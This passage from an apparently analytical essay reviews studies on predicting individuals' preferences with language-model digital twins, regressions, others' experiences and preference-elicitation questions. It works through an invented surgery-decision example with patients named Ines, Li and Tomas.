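Predicting a question's average answer doesn't raise a correlation across people, because the average is the same for everyone who answers that question. Squaring Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.197 gives about 4% of the variance, close to what Ahn and colleagues found. Noise also limits the correlation. If 61.2% of the variance is stable, a perfect prediction of everyone's stable views would correlate with their answers at √0.612, or about 0.78. A correlation of 0.197 is still low compared with 0.78, but less so than compared with 1.

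The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper reported a much higher correlation because it correlated each participant's answers across questions. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, so predicting the average answer to each question can be enough to produce a high correlation of this kind.

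Ahn and colleagues compared language models with the item mean in four datasets, using each study's own published twins or model:

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
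| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted better than the language models every time, but it used other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not have. When nobody has answered a question yet, a language model may give the best available guess. For Ines's operation, though, an adviser could ask earlier patients how they rate life with her condition.

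The choice of score explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. Park and colleagues' revised twins beat the sample's most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. On survey questions with ordered answers, their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 for people's own retest. (This is an estimated correlation between the attitudes behind the answer categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.20.) Park and colleagues' twins probably did better partly because of the questions. Their fullest record included people's other answers to the same survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that often had little to do with the earlier questions.

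### What improves the predictions

In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 predicted deviations better when it had more information about the person, explaining 0.10% of the variance with no information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. All of these models date from 2025. Of the studies covered here, only Park and colleagues' revision tested a model from the second half of 2026. It used different people and questions, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 would do better on Peng and colleagues' outcomes.

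Fine-tuning can make twins look more realistic while making them worse at predicting individuals. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500 itself, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5. The fine-tuned twins disagreed with one another more, but their disagreements matched those between the real people less often.

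Fine-tuning helped more when the training data included the questions the model was later tested on. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in their study. In the social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations for studies in its training data, but only 0.73% for studies outside that data. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77% for the same outside studies.

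People's records can predict more than the language models' low scores suggest. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the facts in a person's record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. For each question, it learned the weights from other people's answers. It explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in Peng and colleagues' studies, two to three times as much as the language models, although training on other people's answers gave it an advantage. On the General Social Survey, a different statistical method trained on other people's answers matched 72.6% of answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 72.8% without such training. When many similar people have already answered the same question, an adviser may not need a language model to predict an individual's answer, and should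 at least compare the model with a simple regression.

How much GPT-4.1-mini could predict depended heavily on the subject of the question. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies people supported, it recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered 0.4 points. This signal, which reflects people's lasting reactions to particular questions, made up 55.7% of the variance on the policy questions and 49.7% on the others, so noise can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the records included each person's party and political ideology, which are closely related to support for policies. However, Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked the information needed for the other questions or the model failed to use it. Political subjects are not always easier to predict,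 since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

### Twins from existing records

A practical twin would probably have to use existing records. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They gave three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) up to 766 of each person's answers and asked them to predict 183 other answers. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.59. The same version of Qwen 3 had a correlation of 0.30 when given only basic demographic facts.

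This correlation is about three times Peng and colleagues' 0.20, but the task was easier. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly chose the 183 questions from the same survey as the record, so many were similar to questions in it. Most were about circumstances, such as work, housing and migration, and only about seven were about attitudes, values or personality. Earlier answers about rent and employment can help predict whether someone owns a car, but predicting whether they would risk an operation is very different. Ahn and colleagues note that Kinzinger and Hartmann did not compare each person's twin with the item mean.

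Existing records can help predict a person's answers when they cover the same subject as the question. In a narrower project, Fawaz and colleagues used people's answers to privacy surveys to write a short profile of each person, revising it until a language model could use it to reproduce the answers already known. Using these profiles, a model predicted the people's other privacy answers with up to 87% accuracy, and did 6 to 17 percentage points better than a model given no personal information. An assistant could use such a profile to decide whether to share someone's location with an app, but would have little reason to use it for medical advice.

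### Near questions and new ones

A test called HugAgent measured how much worse predictions get when circumstances change. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, according to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). The best model matched people's current beliefs 77.6% of the time. For answers about new hypothetical situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 68.6%. Two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time.

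The interviews helped with the new situations, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. But longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more of the conversation. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's attitude would change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but it was right about whether the attitude would change only 49.4% of the time. Advice often depends on knowing whether a preference would change. For example, if Ines wants an operation with a 90% chance of success, her adviser also needs to know whether she would still want it at 70%.

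The invented patients from the surgery example, whose values of *u* had a standard deviation of 0.15, give a sense of how much each kind of evidence could help. Suppose lasting differences in *u* were as predictable as those in Twin-2K-500:

| Evidence about the patient | Lasting differences explained | Standard deviation of *u* that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.150 |
| GPT-4.1-mini twin | 9% | 0.143 |
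| Ridge regression on the same records | 25% | 0.130 |
| The patient's earlier answer to the same question | 61% | 0.093 |

Medical preferences may be easier or harder to predict than survey answers, and a newer model might do better than GPT-4.1-mini. But a twin this weak would leave the adviser almost as uncertain as before, even with hundreds of answers about the patient. If Ines once told her doctor how she would weigh a risk of disability against her condition, the adviser should start with that answer. If she has never considered the question, the adviser should ask her rather than rely on her twin's prediction.

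## What can other people's lives tell someone facing a decision once?

When Ines has left no useful record, an adviser can still use other people's preferences (what they chose or say they would choose) or their experience (how their lives went afterwards). Other patients' preferences offer a first guess at her *u*, the number she puts on life with her condition. Their experience can correct her beliefs about life after an operation, even if she wants something different from most of them.

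### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In a sample story written only to illustrate the format, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. For the survey, the researchers used 28 other stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death.

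In spring 2025, 3,050 people made six choices each. About four weeks later, 2,162 of them made six more, one of which repeated an earlier pair. That gave 31,272 choices in total. The researchers then gave the same pairs to a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American. They did this before publishing any survey results, so the model could not have learned the answers from them.

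When people saw the same pair of stories again, they picked the same one 74% of the time, and two different people shown the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The model therefore predicted a random American's choice better than another American's choice did.

One possible reason is that the model answers more consistently than people do. To separate inconsistency from real disagreement, Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that each person has a lasting preference between two stories, but answers at random with probability ν. The correlation between a person's first and second answers is then (1 − ν)², because both answers have to reflect the preference. It was 0.489, so

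ν = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30

People behaved as if they answered 30% of the questions at random. A random answer matches a person's preference half the time, so they went against their own preference in about 15% of choices.

If everyone had wanted the same lives, two people's answers would also have correlated at 0.489. The actual correlation was 0.217, and the gap reflects real disagreement. The researchers estimated that, on average, 80% of people truly preferred one life in a pair and 20% preferred the other. People split almost evenly on some pairs and agreed almost completely on others.

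The last step estimates λ, how often the model worked out what the majority preferred:

correlation between model and person = λ × (1 − ν for people) × (1 − ν for the model) × (1 − 2 × minority share)

For immediate answers, this is 0.326 = λ × 0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592, so λ is about 0.86. With reasoning, it is 0.92. The calculation assumes the model guesses in the remaining pairs. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.12, so the true value could be 1 or well below 0.86.

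The same estimates imply how well someone could predict a person's choice with better information. The two rows marked "estimated" below follow from them.

| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| The majority's true preference (estimated) | 71% |
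| The same person's choice in the other survey | 74% |
| The person's own true preference (estimated) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 already predicted preferences almost as well as anyone could by knowing only what most people want. Getting from 71% to 85% would require information about the individual.

### Personal details barely helped

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes. One question asked whether the person would rather have a longer life with fewer luxuries or a shorter one with more comforts, a trade-off very close to the one in the stories.

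| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Choices matched, immediate | Choices matched, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Demographics | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Demographics and eight attitudes | 67.8% | 66.6% |

The details changed many of the model's choices but didn't bring them meaningfully closer to the person's own. The researchers suggest that models may not learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences, because much of the text they train on reveals little about who wrote it. The attitudes may still have contained information that a regression fitted to other people's choices could have used, as Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression did with survey answers.

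Abdel Haq and colleagues make a claim about Americans on average, not about any individual's preferences, which they think their study cannot establish. The evidence for their claim is fairly good. When the model answered immediately, its valuations of the 28 stories, apart from the details that varied, accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations.

The model was less reliable on specific trade-offs. Its immediate answers gave a longer life 44% more weight, relative to income, than people's answers did, though that gap could be due to chance. After reasoning, its answers gave a longer life 126% more weight, a statistically significant gap. An adviser that used the weight from the answers after reasoning would push Ines too far towards a longer life. The immediate answers also favoured whichever story came second, while people favoured the first about a fifth as strongly.

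GPT-4.1 and o3 gave broadly similar results, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The study predates OpenAI's current models.

### When the majority is wrong about a person

Suppose 100 people are choosing between a well-paid life that ends at 70 and a modest one that ends at 85, and 80 of them prefer the longer life. An adviser who recommends the longer life to everyone is wrong for 20 people, and cannot tell from the 80% figure who they are. Recommending the shorter life to 20 people at random would not help, because only about four of them would want it.

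The adviser could instead ask each person once. If people slip 15% of the time, as in the life-story study, 12 of the 80 will choose the shorter life by mistake, and 17 of the 20 will choose it because they want it. Following everyone's answer would be right for 85 people. The adviser can still use the majority's preference to decide whose answers to check, since 12 of the 29 people who chose the shorter life did so by mistake. If the adviser asked those 29 again and followed their second answers, the advice would be right for about 93 people, provided that their second slips were unrelated to their first.

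People who agree with the majority on one decision may disagree on the next. If someone has an 80% chance of sharing the majority's preference on each of five unrelated decisions, they have a 33% chance of sharing it on all five. An adviser that always followed the majority would therefore give most people at least one wrong recommendation.

### Learning from a stranger's experience

People who have lived with an outcome know what it is like, while Ines can only imagine it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested how useful that knowledge is. Students predicted how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or about another student's evaluation of them. Those who knew only how another student had reacted to the event made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the event itself.

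Both the participants and independent judges had expected the opposite. Gilbert told The Harvard Crimson that it's natural to want information about the event, but that such information isn't the best basis for a forecast. According to Time magazine, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after learning how poor these tended to be.

The experiments were small, with 25 students in the speed-dating study and 88 in the other, and the events were minor. The students were all undergraduates, so they may have reacted more alike than a random group of patients would.

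Whether a stranger's report predicts a person's reaction better than their own forecast depends on how alike people are. If people's reactions have a standard deviation of σ, one stranger's reaction typically differs from another person's by √2 × σ, and the average of many strangers' reactions differs from it by about σ. Among the invented patients, *u* has a standard deviation of 0.15, so these errors are 0.21 and 0.15. Tomas's own answers typically differ from his true *u* by 0.10, so he should trust them over another patient's. By contrast, Gilbert's students probably reacted similarly to the event but predicted their own reactions poorly.

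People may imagine a severe disability much less accurately than a condition they already have. In a passage quoted by Time, Gilbert and colleagues list earlier findings that people overestimated how unhappy they would be after becoming disabled, getting bad test results or missing a promotion, and how happy they would be after winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge.

An error of this kind could change the advice about surgery. Suppose patients rate how good each life would be for them from 0 to 100, with full health at 100, and those ratings determine their utilities. They imagine the disability at 0, and Tomas puts his condition at 95. If the disability would really be 30 for him, his *u* becomes

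(95 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.93

| True rating of life with the disability | Ines's *u* | Li's *u* | Tomas's *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as they imagine it | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The threshold for surgery is still 0.9. Tomas should therefore change his mind only if he has misjudged the disability by more than 50 points, and Ines and Li should have the operation either way. Tomas would do well to hear from people who live with the disability, but he should treat their reports with some care, because living with it may have changed what they want.

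### Letting a coin decide

Even accurate reports from people who made a big change, such as leaving a marriage, can mislead, because those people were already different from the ones who stayed.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) dealt with this by making part of the choice random. From January 2013, people struggling with a decision could visit a website and toss a simulated coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant keeping things as they were. In about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later.

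Some of them did what the coin said. For the ten decisions that outside raters considered important, heads raised the share of people who made the change by about 11 percentage points. Because the toss was random, the heads and tails groups should have been alike beforehand. If the coin affected happiness only by leading people to change, then

effect of changing = difference in happiness between heads and tails / difference in the share who changed

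At six months, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a 10-point scale. Dividing by 0.112 gives an effect of 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65. At two months, the estimate was 0.55 points, not distinguishable from zero. Less important decisions had no clear effect on happiness at either time. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes, but calls the results "merely suggestive".

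There are several reasons for caution:

- Participants were mostly fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also undecided enough to consult a coin. The estimate applies only to the people it swayed.
- Levitt collected only 8,159 surveys at six months, partly because the experiment ended before some people were due to receive one. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. Levitt estimates that this could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.
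- The coin may have affected happiness in other ways. Someone hoping for permission to quit might feel worse just because it came up tails. Dividing by 0.112 multiplies any such effect by about nine.
- The results for single decisions are very imprecise. Quitting a job appeared to add 5.2 points out of 10, which is too large to take at face value. For having a child, the estimate was −0.45 with a standard error of 1.3, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

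Levitt checked for some of these biases by surveying friends or relatives named by participants. The friends' reports showed no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after the coin landed heads, but at six months this check covered fewer than 500 people.

The study is most relevant to someone like Li, whose *u* of 0.88 makes the options almost equally good. If Levitt is right, people in that position should lean slightly more towards change, although nobody in the study was deciding about surgery. The study gives Tomas no reason to have the operation, since he isn't torn. The average gain also doesn't show which of the people who changed benefited.

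Participants were also poor at predicting their own actions. Among those who said before the toss that they were 100% certain to make the change, only about 80% of those who got heads and fewer than half of those who got tails had made it two months later.

### How predictable individual lives are

Ideally, an adviser would forecast how each option would turn out for a particular person. Researchers have had great difficulty even with the simpler task of predicting what will happen to someone, whatever they choose.

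The best-known early test was the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Its 160 teams received up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

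The researchers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction explains. Predicting the average for everyone scores about 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A formula using four facts chosen by an expert did almost as well. With an R² of 0.2, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is still 89% of what it would be if everyone were predicted to be average.

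To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating the average outcome for each record

Better algorithms and data on more families can reduce the second part. The first part can shrink only if the task changes, for example if researchers collect different facts or predict less far ahead.

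One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him work upstairs again and his grades recovered. The records stopped when he was nine, so they could not have shown this. Another child did badly at school after her father died. The interviews found no small set of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions.

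More recent work suggests that the six outcomes were not unusually difficult to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study of families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A formula using only the most useful fact was nearly as accurate, with a median difference of 0.01. Height, weight, household income and whether the child's biological parents were married were much easier to predict, with R² values of about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers did not test the newest methods, so these figures are not a limit on what AI could do.

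Language models have made some progress in predicting life events. For *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues trained Mistral Small 3.1, an open model, on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It predicted both the event type and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Some of these events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service after its start.

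Other people's outcomes are still useful to Ines. If nine in ten patients like her recover fully and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, 90% is the right estimate of her own chance. An adviser makes a mistake when it presents a forecast as more specific to the person than the evidence supports.

The closest test to a life-altering choice concerned having children. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. They used a survey and, separately, official records covering nearly 6 million people. The main score, F1, combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents whom the model identified, and a perfect score is 1.

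| Prediction | F1 |
|---|---|
| Survey, basic demographic facts | 0.25 |
| Survey, stated intention to have a child | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 |
| Official records, best model | 0.59 |

The survey and the official records covered different groups, but when the researchers tested the best model from each on the same people, the one using official records still did no better than the one using the survey. A language model fine-tuned on people's life histories scored 0.57 on the official records, slightly below a standard statistical method.

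Part of the remaining error is chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and never changed, so the only uncertainty came from chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. Even then, the highest achievable score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94. In the real survey, 12 of the 337 women who had a partner and expected no more children had a child.

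Only 38% of the survey models beat the formula based solely on people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. When the researchers removed those answers from two of the models, accuracy fell substantially, despite the many other facts in the survey. The official records followed people for up to 25 years but did not include their intentions.

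## Can well-chosen questions make up for missing records?

Since people's stated intentions helped so much in predicting births, an adviser has good reason to ask Ines about her operation directly. But asking "How do you feel about surgery?" won't give the adviser a value of *u* to compare with 0.9, so researchers have developed questions whose answers can be turned into numbers.

### Ways of asking

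| Method | What the person does | What it yields | Where it strains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Marks a state of health on a line from 0 to 100 | A quick score | They give nothing up, so the score may not match what they would trade |
| Direct weighting | Divides 100 points among features such as effectiveness and side effects | A weight for each feature | Points are hard to relate to real amounts of benefit or harm |
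| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important features in a small set | The relative importance of features | They can't express how much more one matters |
| Standard gamble | Finds the chance of success at which a risky treatment is as good as their condition | A utility that reflects their attitude to risk | They have to think in probabilities, often of death |
| Time trade-off | Finds how many healthy years are as good as ten with the condition | A utility, with no gamble involved | They have to imagine giving up years of life |
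| Discrete choice experiment | Repeatedly chooses between two described treatments | Trade-off weights, estimated with a choice model | They compare several features at once, many times |
| PAPRIKA | Compares treatments that differ on two features | A weight for each feature | They have to read similar pairs closely |

In a time trade-off, Ines might find ten years with her condition as good as seven in full health. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the condition then has a utility of 0.7. The surgery example puts severe disability at 0 instead, so the adviser also has to ask about that. If she finds ten years with the disability as good as 2.5 healthy ones, her *u* is

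(0.7 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6

A standard gamble between full health and the disability would give *u* without this conversion. It is also closer to the real decision, which is a gamble. Someone who dreads any risk may give a higher *u* in a standard gamble than in a time trade-off.

PAPRIKA stands for "Potentially All Pairwise Rankings of all possible Alternatives". A patient using it might choose between a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill. If the patient prefers A to B and B to C, the software infers that they prefer A to C and skips that comparison.

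In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025) asked people in Germany to try five of these methods. Participants imagined having a severe, progressive disease with three possible treatments, which differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients took them. Of the 258 people who started the survey in February and March 2025, 123 finished it. Just over half of them had a chronic illness. They rated statements about each method from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (fully agree).

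| Method | I could express which treatment I prefer | Too complex | I hope my doctor will use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Direct weighting | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Best-worst scaling | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

People found the two simplest methods easy but too limited. Three said the standard gamble and time trade-off were too theoretical or psychologically burdensome. 82% could imagine a doctor using at least one of the methods to assess their preferences, though several said a doctor should be involved in the decision.

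The sample was highly educated, and people who disliked such exercises may have been more likely to give up. Fusiak and colleagues did not test which method measured preferences most accurately, and they left out discrete choice experiments. With any method, the way questions are asked may partly determine the answers. The study's results are a reason to offer PAPRIKA to patients with time to think, but not to trust its weights more than those from a standard gamble.

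### What a question is worth

A question helps a decision only if some answer to it would change the recommendation. Its value is

value of a question = expected utility of the best option after hearing the answer − expected utility of the best option now

The first term is an average over the answers the person might give. For the invented patients, *u* has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Without asking, the adviser recommends surgery, which has an expected utility of 0.9.

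If the adviser could learn *u* exactly, it would change its advice for patients above 0.9, and each would gain *u* − 0.9. Averaged over all patients, the gain is

σ × [φ(*d*) − *d* × (1 − Φ(*d*))]

Here σ is 0.15, and *d*, the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. φ(*d*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *d*, and 1 − Φ(*d*) is the area under the curve to the right of *d*. The result is 0.15 × (0.319 − 0.67 × 0.252), or about 0.023.

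A real answer contains error. One standard-gamble answer with a typical error of 0.10 gets a weight of 69%, so the adviser's estimates after hearing it have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √0.69, or 0.125. Replacing σ with 0.125, including in *d*, gives a value of about 0.015, roughly two-thirds of the value of knowing *u* exactly. This is worth as much to the average patient as raising an operation's chance of success from 90% to 91.5%.

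These figures depend heavily on the part of the normal curve above 1. Cutting the curve off there limits the gain from declining to 0.1 and makes every question less valuable:

| What the adviser learns | Value, full normal curve | Value, curve cut off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Four answers with independent errors | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| *u* exactly | 0.023 | 0.008 |

With the cut-off, a single high answer is usually not enough to recommend against surgery, and it takes four answers to get two-thirds of the possible value. An adviser that used the full curve might stop after one question, because it would expect three more to add little. The choice of curve matters most for patients like Tomas.

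The adviser can use the same calculation to choose which question to ask. Suppose patients answer without error, and the adviser can ask whether they would accept an operation with a given chance of success. A question about an 80% chance divides the patients in half, so it provides the most information about *u*. But on the full curve it is worth only 0.010, and with the cut-off it is worth nothing, because surgery remains the better choice whatever the patient answers. A question about a 90% chance divides them less evenly, but the answer determines which option is better, so the question is worth as much as knowing *u* exactly. An adaptive method repeats this calculation after each answer and stops when the best remaining question is worth less than the time it would take and the distress it would cause.

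Minimax regret is an alternative that needs no estimate of how common each *u* is. Regret is the utility lost by not choosing the best option, and the adviser recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the largest possible regret is 0.1 for surgery and 0.9 for declining, so the adviser recommends surgery. Suppose Tomas then says he would refuse an operation with an 85% chance of success. His *u* must be at least 0.85, so the largest possible regret is still 0.1 for surgery but only 0.05 for declining, and the adviser now recommends declining. The adviser next asks the question whose least helpful answer would leave the smallest maximum regret.

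This method is useful for a rare decision where nobody has surveyed earlier patients. But it gives an extremely unusual *u* as much influence as a common one. In its simplest form it also treats every answer as exact, so one mistaken answer can exclude the person's true *u*. For Ines's operation, where an adviser could learn from other patients, the calculation with a prior makes better use of the evidence.

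### Tests of adaptive questioning

Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) compared questions chosen for the treatment decision with questions chosen for general information in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. They simulated a clinician comparing patients' outcomes under two drugs for Parkinson's disease, with each outcome described by 13 symptoms and side effects. When one drug had a mild advantage that varied between patients, choosing questions for the treatment decision reduced the loss from wrong treatment choices to about a third of the next-best method's loss after 80 comparisons. When the drugs had nearly identical effects, it did no better than the other adaptive methods.

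The aim was to learn an average clinician's judgements, and few patients would sit through 80 comparisons. The simulated clinician also followed a fixed formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works under real disagreement or fatigue.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of the same name that predicts people's survey answers from a few well-chosen questions. It used the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. For each of 848 American and British respondents, the software chose questions one at a time, looked up the answers the person had already given, and then predicted eight others. It used an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's full set of answers would have provided. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single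 scale, achieved at most 42% of that improvement.

However, that improvement was small. The two methods differed by only 1.65 percentage points, which implies that the full questionnaire improved accuracy by roughly three points. The survey also contains many related questions, so an answer about religion can help predict one about sexual ethics. On a second survey, about medicine, science and beliefs about the world, asking a quarter of the questions with VISTA kept 62.5% of the improvement. Xu and colleagues made the predictions with Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, and did not test newer models. People had answered both surveys in full, and might respond differently to a short one that jumped between subjects.

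Deciding what to ask about is another problem. A list of standard questions about surgery might not reveal that Ines cares for her sister. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an investment adviser, run on Claude Opus 4.7, that first looks for considerations that matter to the user and then asks questions to find out how much each one matters. It can combine choices, firm rules and free-text remarks in one estimate of the user's preferences. GUIDE gave better early recommendations than previous methods, but this result comes only from simulated investors.

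### Interviews led by language models

A language model can write its own questions and follow up on what a person says. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this method, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The study recruited 388 people, and GPT-4 questioned many of them for five minutes. The questions covered which articles they wanted to read, when stealing bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases.

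The interviews generally improved predictions over having no information about the person. In six of ten comparisons, they also led to better predictions than a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences, and people generally found them no more demanding than writing the paragraph. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer can catch such gaps by asking about specific cases.

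GPT-4 is now an old model, and a comparison with a fixed list of questions is more important. Two 2026 studies made that comparison using newer models.

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American homeowners to two kinds of spoken interview about windows and doors. GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 of them and asked follow-up questions, while 154 answered fixed questions on the same topics. Those interviewed by GPT-5.1 spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes for those given fixed questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then acted as each person's digital twin and predicted their reactions to real advertisements.

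*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) studied dilemmas without a correct answer. DeepSeek models asked 46 adults ten broad questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and 26 of them also answered four fixed follow-ups. GPT-5 used the transcripts to predict each person's choices.

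| Study and target | Adaptive interview | Fixed questions | No interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, ratings of advertisements | 74.3% | 74.2% | about 73% |
| Su and colleagues, answers to dilemmas | 40.2% | 39.4% | 39.2% |

Again, only comparisons within a row are fair. The model without an interview was given people's demographics in the first row but no information about them in the second, where its figure covers all 46 people instead of the 26 who answered both kinds of follow-up. Across all 46, predicting the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time, slightly more often than any prediction based on the interviews.

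The studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit from adaptive questions, and the best current models might make better use of the transcripts. But Su and colleagues found that the main problem was missing information in the transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 453 wrong predictions and, for 85% of them, found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. An OpenAI model repeated the check and found an even higher share. The follow-up questions did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. The interviews revealed people's general traits but not what they would do when two of their values conflicted. Preparing an agent to speak for a patient would therefore require questions closer to the decisions the agent might face.

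Similarly, Deng and colleagues predicted ratings better when the twin also received the person's reaction to another advertisement of the same type. For Ines, one question about a different operation with similar risks is probably more useful than an hour of conversation about her childhood and fears.

Adaptive interviews were better than fixed questions at discovering what people care about. Deng and colleagues counted the distinct needs that customers mentioned, such as lower energy bills or a trustworthy installer. Customers mentioned 238 needs in the GPT-5.1 interviews and 188 in response to the fixed questions, although more people answered the fixed questions. An adviser could use such an interview to find what matters to someone in a decision, then measure the trade-offs with a standard gamble or paired choices.

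People may enjoy an AI interview without wanting to do another. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interview more engaging than a standard survey, but many preferred the survey for the next round. Those who had chosen to speak instead of type strongly preferred the interview.

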